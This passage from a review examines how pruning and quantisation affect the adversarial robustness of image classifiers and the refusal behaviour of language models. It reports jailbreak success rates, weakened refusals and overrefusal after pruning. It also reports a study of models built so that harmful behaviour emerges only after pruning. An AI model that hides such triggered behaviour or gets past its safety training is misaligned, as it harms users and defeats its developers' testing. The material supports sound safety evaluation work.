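| Ye and colleagues | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 71.17 / 37.21 | 74.65 / 41.59 | 74.76 / 39.92 | 57.69 / 31.30 |
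| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 72.21 / 38.80 | 78.12 / 42.78 | 78.31 / 43.81 | 70.59 / 35.56 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 76.33 / 28.95 | 80.18 / 45.09 | 67.50 / 30.49 | 58.36 / 15.43 |
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.11 / 45.50 | 80.18 / 45.09 | 80.70 / 42.83 | 79.42 / 42.02 |
| Flying Bird | – | 80.69 / 46.49 | 75.40 / 42.02 | – | 76.72 / 43.95 | 72.49 / 40.49 |

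The best specialised method beats plain magnitude pruning by about seven or eight points at 90% sparsity and about 15 at 99%. Adding LAMP to magnitude pruning takes almost no extra computation and cuts that lead to about four points at 90% sparsity and nine at 99%. On ResNet18 at 99%, magnitude pruning with LAMP was more robust than five of the ten specialised methods. HARP and Flying Bird, the only methods to stay above 40% at 99% sparsity, both let sparsity vary between layers. Piras and colleagues suspect that this explains the two methods' lead, which fits the earlier finding that HYDRA improved greatly on CIFAR-10 with LAMP's layer sparsities.

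The dense networks also differ, which makes some methods look better at pruning than they are. At 90% sparsity, the ResNet18 pruned by Ye and colleagues' method lost only 0.7 points of robust accuracy, while HARP's lost 4.1. HARP's network was still more robust, because the dense network it was pruned from had started five points higher. At 99% sparsity, Ye and colleagues' method lost more than HARP, 7.2 points compared with 4.0.

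Pruning usually reduces robust accuracy proportionally more than clean accuracy. At 99% sparsity, HYDRA's ResNet18 lost 7.1 points of clean accuracy (9% of the dense network's value) and 8.1 points of robust accuracy (17%). The gap is widest for PwoA, whose ResNet18 lost 5 points of clean accuracy and 20.5 points of robust accuracy, so it would look better than HYDRA's if tested only on clean images. Copying a robust network seems to preserve robustness less well as the number of weights shrinks.

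The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Among three leading methods, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, Flying Bird in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA at larger ones. A comparison at 8/255 alone therefore favours Flying Bird.

### How repeatable the losses are

The benchmark suggests that HARP's ResNet18 loses four points of robust accuracy by 90% sparsity and no more by 99%. Later results suggest a different pattern. In their 2025 paper on S2AP, Piras and colleagues used HARP to prune a ResNet18 whose dense version had 49.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as the benchmark's 49.48%. The pruned network had 49.47% accuracy at 90% sparsity and 42.24% at 99%. By these figures, robust accuracy doesn't fall up to 90% sparsity but is seven points lower at 99%.

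The two papers come from overlapping groups and use the same method, architecture, dataset and attack. Their disagreement of three or four points is as large as many of the gaps between methods in the table, so small differences in rank mean little.

Pruning reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. HARP compressed networks on CIFAR-10 with little loss of accuracy, but the losses were larger when Piras and colleagues used it to prune a ResNet50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The dense network had 60.25% clean accuracy and 36.82% robust accuracy. At 80% sparsity, clean accuracy rose slightly to 61.48%, but robust accuracy fell to 33.01%. At 90%, they were 54.93% and 24.05%, so the network had lost about a tenth of its clean accuracy and a third of its robust accuracy. At 99%, they were only 28.65% and 12.92%.

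### What structured pruning costs

Removing filters reduced robustness more than removing the same share of individual weights, for every method in the CIFAR-10 benchmark except Twin-Rep:

| Method | ResNet18, dense | ResNet18, 50% | ResNet18, 90% | VGG16, dense | VGG16, 50% | VGG16, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 79.06 / 44.42 | 79.27 / 42.68 | 70.53 / 37.30 | 74.65 / 41.59 | 74.58 / 39.67 | 58.58 / 31.79 |
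| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.44 / 44.79 | 76.41 / 28.56 | 80.18 / 45.09 | 66.33 / 30.15 | 57.71 / 18.39 |
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 77.38 / 42.73 | 77.88 / 41.59 | 80.18 / 45.09 | 76.70 / 40.01 | 66.45 / 35.62 |
| Twin-Rep | – | 79.90 / 45.58 | 78.41 / 44.30 | – | 77.65 / 43.13 | 76.26 / 42.14 |

With the other three methods, both networks were less robust at 50% structured sparsity than at 90% unstructured sparsity. The benchmark has no magnitude baseline for filters, so it can't show how much the specialised methods gain over deleting the smallest filters.

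The structured and unstructured networks being compared may differ in size. Piras and colleagues use "parameter" for both individual weights and whole filters. If 90% structured sparsity means that a tenth of the filters remain, each layer also receives a tenth of its former inputs and keeps only about 1% of its weights. It would then be fairer to compare it with 99% unstructured sparsity. HARP's ResNet18 would still be more robust with unstructured pruning, at 45.50% compared with 41.59%, but the difference would disappear for Ye and colleagues' method.

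### How much memory sparsity saves

A dense layer with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits. At 90% sparsity, 100,000 weights remain, but the device must also store the position of each one. If each position takes a 16-bit index, each remaining weight needs 48 bits and the layer needs 4.8 million. The layer therefore has a tenth of the weights but is only about 6.7 times smaller.

In general, for sparsity s, b bits per value and i bits per index,

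compression = b / ((1 − s)(b + i)).

An alternative to indices is a bitmap, which uses one bit for every position in the original layer to mark whether its weight survived. The table compares each format with a dense layer that uses the same number of bits per value:

| Sparsity | 32-bit values, 16-bit indices | 16-bit values, 16-bit indices | 32-bit values, bitmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.0× | 1.9× |
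| 90% | 6.7× | 5.0× | 7.6× |
| 99% | 66.7× | 50.0× | 24.2× |

With 16-bit values and indices, 50% sparsity saves no space. The bitmap takes less space than the indices at low sparsity but more at very high sparsity, because its size stays the same as weights are removed. A 16-bit index can address only 65,536 positions, so a large layer also needs a little extra data to mark where each row or block begins.

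### Why deleted weights often save little time

A processor saves time on a sparse network only if it can skip the zero weights, and graphics processors (GPUs) aren't built to skip them one at a time. They split matrices into blocks and multiply each block as a unit. If 90% of the weights are zero in random places, a block of 4 × 4 weights is entirely zero only 19% of the time, and a block of 8 × 8 about 0.1% of the time, so nearly every larger block still needs processing. According to *A Novel Compiler Transformation for Fast Sparse Matrix Multiplication in GPUs* (2025), sparse networks commonly run on GPUs with ordinary dense multiplication, which also computes the products with zero.

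Special routines for sparse matrices can skip multiplications by zero, but they have to store indices and read memory in an irregular order. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that at moderate sparsity, this overhead often exceeds the savings from the skipped multiplications.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, report that no earlier GPU routine was faster than dense multiplication at around 50% sparsity. The GPU's fastest sparse units accept only the 2:4 pattern, with at most two nonzero weights in every group of four. If pruning keeps half the weights at random, an average of 5 groups in 16 keep three or four weights and break the pattern. Slower parts of the chip must then decode the positions of the remaining weights.

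Lu and colleagues get around this by moving the surplus weights, about 18% of the survivors, into empty slots in other groups. A compact code records where each one came from, and a separate list holds those that still don't fit, which are less than 1%. On matrices from language models, their routine was the first to beat dense multiplication on recent GPUs with fast memory. Unstructured sparsity can therefore save time on a GPU, but only with software written for it.

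Other chips are better suited to unstructured sparsity. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) uses Loihi 2, a research chip that computes only when signals arrive and benefits most at 90% sparsity or more.

Structured pruning avoids these problems because it leaves smaller dense layers. Halving the filters in two consecutive layers cuts the second layer's weights and multiplications to a quarter. Engineers may therefore have to choose between pruning that saves time and pruning that preserves robustness, as Barsbey and colleagues' filter-pruning results also suggest.

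Not all the evidence points this way. In the S2AP paper, Piras and colleagues removed whole channels until the network needed 4 or 15 times fewer operations per image. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Network and method | Dense | 4 times fewer operations | 15 times fewer operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, HARP | 49.36% | 49.60% | 48.28% |
| ResNet18, HYDRA | 49.36% | 49.32% | 38.69% |
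| VGG16, HARP | 45.09% | 47.37% | 37.38% |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 45.09% | 47.02% | 33.15% |

A fourfold cut in computation did not reduce robustness here, although the extra rounds of training may explain why VGG16 improved. In the benchmark, however, HARP's ResNet18 lost almost seven points at 50% structured sparsity, which cuts computation about fourfold at most. It is therefore unclear how much moderate structured pruning reduces robustness. Heavy structured pruning is riskier, since three of the four networks lost between 8 and 12 points at the fifteenfold cut.

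### Sparsity and robust overfitting

Sparsity can also help during adversarial training. A dense network's accuracy on attacked test images often peaks partway through training and then falls, while its accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Chen and colleagues tested whether sparsity reduces this effect, known as robust overfitting.

The Flying Bird method starts with a random mask and changes it during adversarial training. Every 2,000 training steps, it deletes a share of the smallest surviving weights. It then restores the same number of connections where the loss gradient is largest, starting each weight at zero. A variant called Flying Bird+ also adjusts the total number of weights. It prunes more if the gap between training and test robustness has widened in most of the recent epochs, and restores more if the validation loss has stopped changing.

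A simpler method, Robust Bird, trains a dense network on ordinary images for a few epochs and tracks the mask, meaning which weights magnitude pruning would remove. Once the mask stops changing much, it prunes the network and trains the remaining weights adversarially. On CIFAR-100, masks found with ordinary training worked slightly better than masks found with adversarial training, which suggests that finding a good mask doesn't always require attacks.

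Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and attacked it with 20-step PGD at 8/255. "Best" is the test result from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images, and "final" is the test result after the last epoch. Flying Bird+ starts with the listed share of weights and then adjusts it.

| Network | Weights kept | Best | Final | Training computation |
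|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 51.10% | 43.61% | 100% |
| Small dense | 20% | 49.04% | 44.18% | 9% |
| Small dense | 10% | 46.81% | 45.48% | 3% |
| Magnitude, one-shot | 10% | 49.31% | 46.11% | 114% |
| Robust Bird | 10% | 49.09% | 46.56% | 17% |
| Flying Bird+ | 20% | 51.70% | 47.51% | 16% |
| Flying Bird+ | 10% | 50.88% | 49.27% | 9% |

The dense network lost 7.5 points after its peak, while the Flying Bird+ network with 10% of the weights lost 1.6. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images also shrank, from 38.8 points to 15.2. On Tiny ImageNet, the drop after the peak shrank from 5.1 points to 1.3 with Flying Bird+ at 20% of the weights.

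The sparse network's advantage mostly disappears if the engineer stops training at the right time. At their best epochs, the dense network and both versions of Flying Bird+ were within a percentage point of each other. The results were similar under AutoAttack, where Flying Bird+ with 20% of the weights had 47.06% robust accuracy at its best epoch and 44.09% at the end of training, compared with 47.41% and 41.59% for the dense network. Stopping the dense network early was better than training the sparse one to the end. Sparsity reduces the robustness lost by training for too long, but it hardly raises the highest robustness the network can reach.

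Lower capacity seems to explain part of this protection. The small dense network with 10% of the weights finished with higher robust accuracy than the full dense network, although its peak was more than four points lower. Flying Bird+ reached a high peak and lost little robust accuracy afterward.

If the hardware skips every zero, Flying Bird+ trains with 84% fewer arithmetic operations when it keeps 20% of the weights, and 91% fewer when it keeps 10%. An ordinary GPU running dense multiplication does not skip zeros, so it would save little or no training time. Magnitude pruning saves no operations during training even on hardware that skips zeros, because it begins by training the dense network in full.

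### A smaller dense network

The same experiment helps an engineer decide between pruning a large network and training a small dense one. With 10% of the weights, Flying Bird+'s best accuracy under PGD was about four percentage points higher than the small dense network's. This is consistent with Timpl and colleagues' finding that spreading a fixed number of weights over a wider network can improve robustness in ordinarily trained networks.

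However, networks with the same number of weights can require different amounts of computation. The Flying Bird+ network needed 8.6% of the full network's operations per image, compared with 3.1% for the small dense one. A convolutional layer reuses each weight at many positions in the image, so the amount of computation depends on which layers keep their weights.

The small dense network with 20% of the weights is a fairer match, because it needed 9.0% of the operations. Flying Bird+ at 10% was still more robust, with 50.88% compared with 49.04% at their best epochs, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher. The sparse network is therefore the better choice in this experiment if the chip can skip zeros. Otherwise, the small dense network would run much faster but be about two points less robust.

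### Fewer bits per weight

Quantisation shrinks a network by storing each weight with fewer bits instead of deleting weights. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes the weights four times smaller and needs no indices. Rehman and Shafique compared it with pruning on their brain-signal decoders, using the same PGD attack:

| Decoder | Version | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 32-bit, dense | 57.39% | 22.83% |
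| EEGNet | 50% sparsity | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| ShallowConvNet | 32-bit, dense | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 50% sparsity | 57.47% | 42.12% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Quantisation, like pruning, changed accuracy under attack by less than one point. But pruning to 50% sparsity with 16-bit indices would make the weights only 1.3 times smaller, so quantisation saved much more memory for the same robustness. The study doesn't cover quantisation of adversarially trained networks.

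Lower precision doesn't guarantee speed either. Rehman and Shafique ran the 8-bit decoders on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small embedded computer. ShallowConvNet took 26% less time and used 21% less power, but EEGNet took about twice as long as before because part of it still ran in 32 bits and converting between formats took extra time. Predictions on the device matched those in the simulation for 95% to 98% of inputs, with or without an attack, so the robustness results should largely hold on real hardware.

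### Faulty memory

A compressed network on a cheap chip may also have to cope with broken memory cells. In August 2026, Dangarikar and Merkel simulated stuck-at-zero faults, in which a stored weight becomes zero and stays there. Such a fault does the same to a weight as pruning does, except that it strikes at random and no fine-tuning follows. They disabled a growing share of the surviving weights in their adversarially trained MNIST networks. The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations for the faulty networks:

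| Weights pruned | Clean, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | PGD, no faults | PGD, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 91.2% | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 91.3% | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 89.6% | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

The results show no clear sign that faults harm pruned networks more than unpruned ones, even though pruned networks have fewer weights to spare. The networks with 40% of their weights pruned did best, but the five runs varied too much to establish that moderate pruning protects against faults. When 80% of the surviving weights failed, every network's accuracy was close to chance.

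Adversarial training had a clearer effect than pruning. Among unpruned networks, adversarially trained ones lost clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinarily trained ones, and the gap became noticeable beyond 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that faults push the decision boundary back towards the images. Another possible reason is that adversarial training leaves fewer weights near zero, as Ye and colleagues found in VGG-16, so a random fault is more likely to remove an important weight.

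The simulation covers only faults in the weights. A device that stores a sparse network in compressed form also depends on the stored indices, and a fault in one could attach a weight to the wrong input instead of removing it.

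## Pruned language models and resistance to harmful prompts

Engineers also prune large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models have billions of weights and write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with a crime. A pruned model may no longer refuse everything that the dense model refused.

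### From altered images to altered text

Someone attacking a language model changes text instead of pixels, and succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer that its developers trained it not to give. A prompt that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. These attacks usually have no equivalent of the perturbation budget, since the attacker can add or rewrite as much text as they like.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get an answer the test counts as harmful, so lower is better. Researchers also use the term when the prompts are plain harmful requests with no adversarial text, which test whether the model refuses at all.

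The measured attack success rate depends on how the test classifies answers. Some tests look for phrases such as "I cannot" and count every other answer as a success for the attacker, so a broken model that writes nonsense looks dangerous. Others use a second language model to judge how harmful each answer is, and a broken model can then look safe because its answers are useless. A change in attack success after pruning may therefore reflect weaker refusal, lower general ability or greater sensitivity to adversarial text.

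### Pruning without retraining

Retraining a model with billions of weights takes a lot of compute, so engineers often prune language models without fine-tuning them afterwards. Two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, first run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to measure how active each input to a layer is.

Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input:

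S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂,

where W_ij connects input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of input j over all the calibration tokens. For each output, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Suppose an output has a weight of 0.5 on an input with norm 1 and a weight of 0.1 on an input with norm 10. Their scores are 0.5 and 1, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first, while magnitude pruning would delete the smaller one.

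SparseGPT also takes account of how the inputs vary together. Its score is

W_ij² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]_jj,

where X holds the layer's inputs and λ is a constant that keeps the inverse stable. If the inputs were uncorrelated and λ were zero, this would be the square of Wanda's score. SparseGPT works through each layer in blocks, typically of 128 columns. After deleting weights from a block, it adjusts the remaining ones to keep the layer's output close to the original.

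Plain magnitude pruning does much worse without retraining. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score to 0% on several standard benchmarks.

The choice of calibration data could affect safety. If an input to a layer is active mainly when the model processes harmful requests, its norm will be small on calibration text that contains none. Wanda and SparseGPT will then tend to delete the weights applied to that input. Pruning rules for image classifiers have the same problem when they use only clean images.

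### How often pruned models answer harmful requests

Egashira and colleagues tested three ordinary models before and after pruning, as a baseline for another experiment. They sent each model 300 harmful requests, and a separate language model rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers rated 4 or 5.

| Pruning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
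| None | 7.7% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| SparseGPT, 20% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 25.0% | 18.7% | 17.0% |

At 20% sparsity, no figure differed from the dense model's by more than five requests out of 300. At 50%, Qwen and Llama gave harmful answers at least about twice as often as before pruning, while OLMo changed little. The 2:4 pattern was worse in every case, although it also removes half the weights. It must delete two weights from every group of four, even if three of them matter.

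Unfortunately, 2:4 is also the pattern that makes a model faster. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B pruned with Wanda to the 2:4 pattern processed 72% more tokens per second than the dense model, while unstructured pruning to 50% gave only a 2% increase.

Pruned models also refused more harmless questions. When Egashira and colleagues asked the models 1,500 ordinary questions, pruning with Wanda's 2:4 pattern raised the refusal rate from 0.4% to 4.1% for Qwen, from 0.5% to 1.8% for Llama and from 2.5% to 6.9% for OLMo. Heavy pruning seems to have made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than more willing to answer everything.

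### Lost refusal and lost ability

Von Rad and colleagues measured refusal and general ability. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The table's last column shows the share of plain harmful requests the model refused.

| Model and pruning | MMLU | GSM8K | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense | 61.4% | 76.8% | 87.0% |
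| Wanda, 50% | 40.6% | 19.5% | 77.9% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 48.3% | 36.9% | 80.1% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.6% | 4.4% | 59.5% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 28.3% | 9.3% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, dense | 71.8% | 86.7% | 91.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 67.0% | 75.8% | 85.9% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 66.7% | 74.9% | 81.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 54.3% | 39.4% | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 55.6% | 41.9% | 79.4% |

Llama's refusals fell along with its general ability, and its pruned versions rank in the same order in all three columns. With the 2:4 pattern, it scored close to chance on MMLU, so it may have failed to refuse some requests because it no longer understood them well. In Qwen, by contrast, moving from 50% unstructured sparsity to 2:4 with Wanda nearly halved the GSM8K score but lowered refusals by only two points.

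Von Rad and colleagues conclude that the ability a model retains after compression doesn't predict its safety. Across 17 compressed models, they found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the two. However, their safety score averages refusal of plain harmful requests with two other tests, which can hide a loss on one of them. Llama pruned to 50% with Wanda scored 100.67, where 100 means no change, even though its refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell by nine points.

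One of those other tests uses jailbreak prompts, and its results look unreliable. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled answers. Identical scores also recur suspiciously often for a test with 1,300 prompts. Qwen scored 35.00% at 50% sparsity with both Wanda and SparseGPT, and 81.94% with both at 2:4 sparsity. Three of Llama's four pruned versions scored 90.97%. The repeated scores may be a copying error, which would also affect the correlation.

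Storing each weight in 4 bits preserved refusal better than pruning did. With AWQ, a quantisation method that uses calibration data, Llama refused 87.1% of the harmful requests and Qwen 89.4%. Llama also shrank from 15.0 to 5.4 gigabytes.

### Added sensitivity to adversarial text

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed half the weights from two Llama models and tested them on 100 harmful requests. They tested plain requests separately from requests with adversarial text. For Wanda, they compared two kinds of calibration data: general instructions with safety-related examples removed, and harmful requests paired with refusals.

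| Model and pruning | Calibration data | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, dense | – | 16% | 9% |
| Wanda | general instructions | 17% | 24% |
| Wanda | refusals | 17% | 13% |
| Magnitude | – | 60% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, dense | – | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda | general instructions | 4% | 13% |
| Wanda | refusals | 1% | 4% |

The Llama-2 results with general instructions are the clearest sign that pruning can make a model more sensitive to adversarial text. After pruning, attack success hardly changed on plain requests but rose from 9% to 24% with adversarial text. If pruning had weakened refusal in general, both figures would have risen. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, because Chhabra and Khalili sent the plain requests without the usual chat formatting, which may be why the dense Llama-2 did worse on them.

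Calibrating on refusals prevented much of the damage, as one would expect from Wanda's scoring formula. But the calibration and test requests came from the same collection, so the benefit might be smaller for unfamiliar kinds of harm.

The 60% attack success rate for magnitude pruning probably overstates the danger. Chhabra and Khalili counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, and the magnitude-pruned model was much less capable than the others. It scored about 69% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 79% for the model pruned with Wanda using general instructions.

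They also propose an explanation for the loss of safety. In a dense language model, refusal depends largely on one direction in the model's hidden features, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They found a corresponding direction in every compressed model. Its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means the same direction, was at least 0.99 in the quantised models but ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in the pruned ones.

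The paper's own figures count against this explanation. In both Llama models, calibrating on refusals moved the refusal direction farther from the original than calibrating on general instructions did, but produced the safer model. For Llama-2, the similarity to the original direction was 0.35 with refusals and 0.54 with general instructions. For Llama-3, it was 0.73 and 0.90. Some of the directions also came from different layers, which could lower their similarity even if refusal worked just as well.

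Strengthening the original direction in one layer of the pruned model helped it resist harmful prompts, without clearly reducing its general ability. With general-instruction calibration, this change cut the success rate of attacks using adversarial text by 41% for Llama-2, to about 14%, and by 17% for Llama-3, to about 11%.

In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary tasks with altered text, where a wrong answer matters more than a harmful one. Llama-3.1-8B's robustness score fell from 71.6% to 61.0% with unstructured Wanda pruning and to 47.3% with the 2:4 pattern. The score combines results on altered text and on unfamiliar kinds of input, and doesn't subtract errors on unaltered text, so general loss of ability may explain some of the fall.

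Light pruning may have the opposite effect. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) pruned three models with Wanda and tested them on 225 harmful tasks combined with ten jailbreak prompts. Removing up to 20% of the weights in the attention layers made LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna 1.3 refuse more often. Mistral changed little, and heavier pruning seemed to reduce safety. This resembles the rise and fall that Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers. Egashira and colleagues saw no clear change at 20% sparsity, but they used newer models and a different set of requests.

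### A claim about models on edge devices

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reviews language models on phones, office servers and other local hardware. It makes the stronger claim that pruning narrows the gap between harmless and adversarial prompts in a model's hidden features, which makes jailbreaks harder to recognise. This is plausible, but the review reports no experiment on pruning.

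Its experiments compare six small models at full precision and with 4-bit weights, using ten harmful prompts. In total, the models refused 47 of 60 times at full precision and 48 of 60 times with 4-bit weights, and no model's number of refusals changed by more than one. One of the models, a version of Llama-3.2, already had 4-bit weights in the full-precision test and used the same amount of memory in both tests. These results don't show that quantisation weakened refusal, and they provide no evidence about pruning.

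The literature cited in the review does not establish the claim either. Huang and colleagues cite *Pruning for Protection* for the idea that pruning disrupts safety-related features, but its main finding was that moderate pruning increased refusals. A direct test would measure the distance between the features of harmless and adversarial prompts in a dense model and in its pruned copies, then check whether jailbreaks succeed more often when that distance is smaller. The test would need to account for the overall scale of the features, as with distortion in image classifiers.

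There is more support for Huang and colleagues' practical advice to consider safety when choosing which weights to prune. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) did this by protecting the parts of a model that matter for refusal. At 30% pruning, its refusal rates were up to 50% higher than those of the method it builds on, for the same amount of computation. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) changes SparseGPT to reduce social bias, but it also reduced unsafe answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers 19.0% of the time when pruned with this method, compared with 26.5% with ordinary SparseGPT.

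### Removing weights linked to harmful answers

Pruning can also be a way to make a model safer. In April 2026, Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, removed about 3% of a model's weights, chosen because they contribute more to unsafe answers than to safe ones. The method works as follows:

1. Collect answers from the model and use a safety classifier to sort them into safe and unsafe. Keep a small, varied set of each.
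2. Compute a Wanda score for every weight on each set, counting only the tokens in the answers and ignoring those in the prompts.
3. Divide each weight's unsafe score by its safe score, and adjust the ratios so that they are comparable between parts of the model.
4. Find the part whose highest-ranked weights stand out most, and delete the top 10% of its weights.
5. Recompute the scores and repeat until at least 3% of the weights are gone.

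The ratio in step 3 is

I = S_unsafe / (S_safe + c),

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an input with norm 6 during unsafe answers and 2 during safe ones. Its scores are 3 and 1, so the ratio is 3. A weight of 0.01 on the same input has scores of 0.06 and 0.02, and again a ratio of 3. The size of the weight cancels out almost completely, so the rule mostly picks out inputs that are unusually active during unsafe answers.

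Pruning for size targets weights that have little effect on any text, so it can often remove half of a model and leave it usable. Si and colleagues' rule can select large weights that the model uses all the time, so removing even 3% can badly damage it. When they made the whole cut at once, spread evenly over the model, Mistral-7B's score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 2.70. Pruning in rounds while comparing several candidate models kept the score at 7.13.

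The version pruned in rounds was much harder to jailbreak. Across four published attacks, success rates on Mistral-7B fell from 45.7–54.0% to 0.67–21.8%. Without any attack, the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests fell from 22.8% to 1.17%.

Part of this gain came from refusing more prompts of every kind, as the pruned model refused 46.0% of harmless test questions, up from 22.7% before pruning. In two larger Mistral models, refusals of harmless questions rose less, by about eight percentage points, while unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3% in one and from 15.8% to 3.8% in the other. An alternative that adds a long safety instruction to every prompt resisted three of the four attacks better than the pruned model and nearly matched it on the fourth, but it refused 59.7% of harmless questions.

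*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also found that targeted pruning reduced harmful answers under five further kinds of attack. Neither result suggests that pruning for size would make a model safer. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that safety training tends to rely on a small share of a model's neurons, so a pruning method that ignores safety could damage those neurons.

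### Testing the model that people will use

A dense model's safety results don't carry over reliably to its pruned copies. In October 2025, Egashira and colleagues also showed that someone can publish a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after a user prunes it. Whoever prunes a model should therefore test the pruned version for safety, and repeat the tests after any change to the pruning method, sparsity pattern or calibration data. The tests should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless questions and a check of general ability, so that a broken model isn't mistaken for a safe one.
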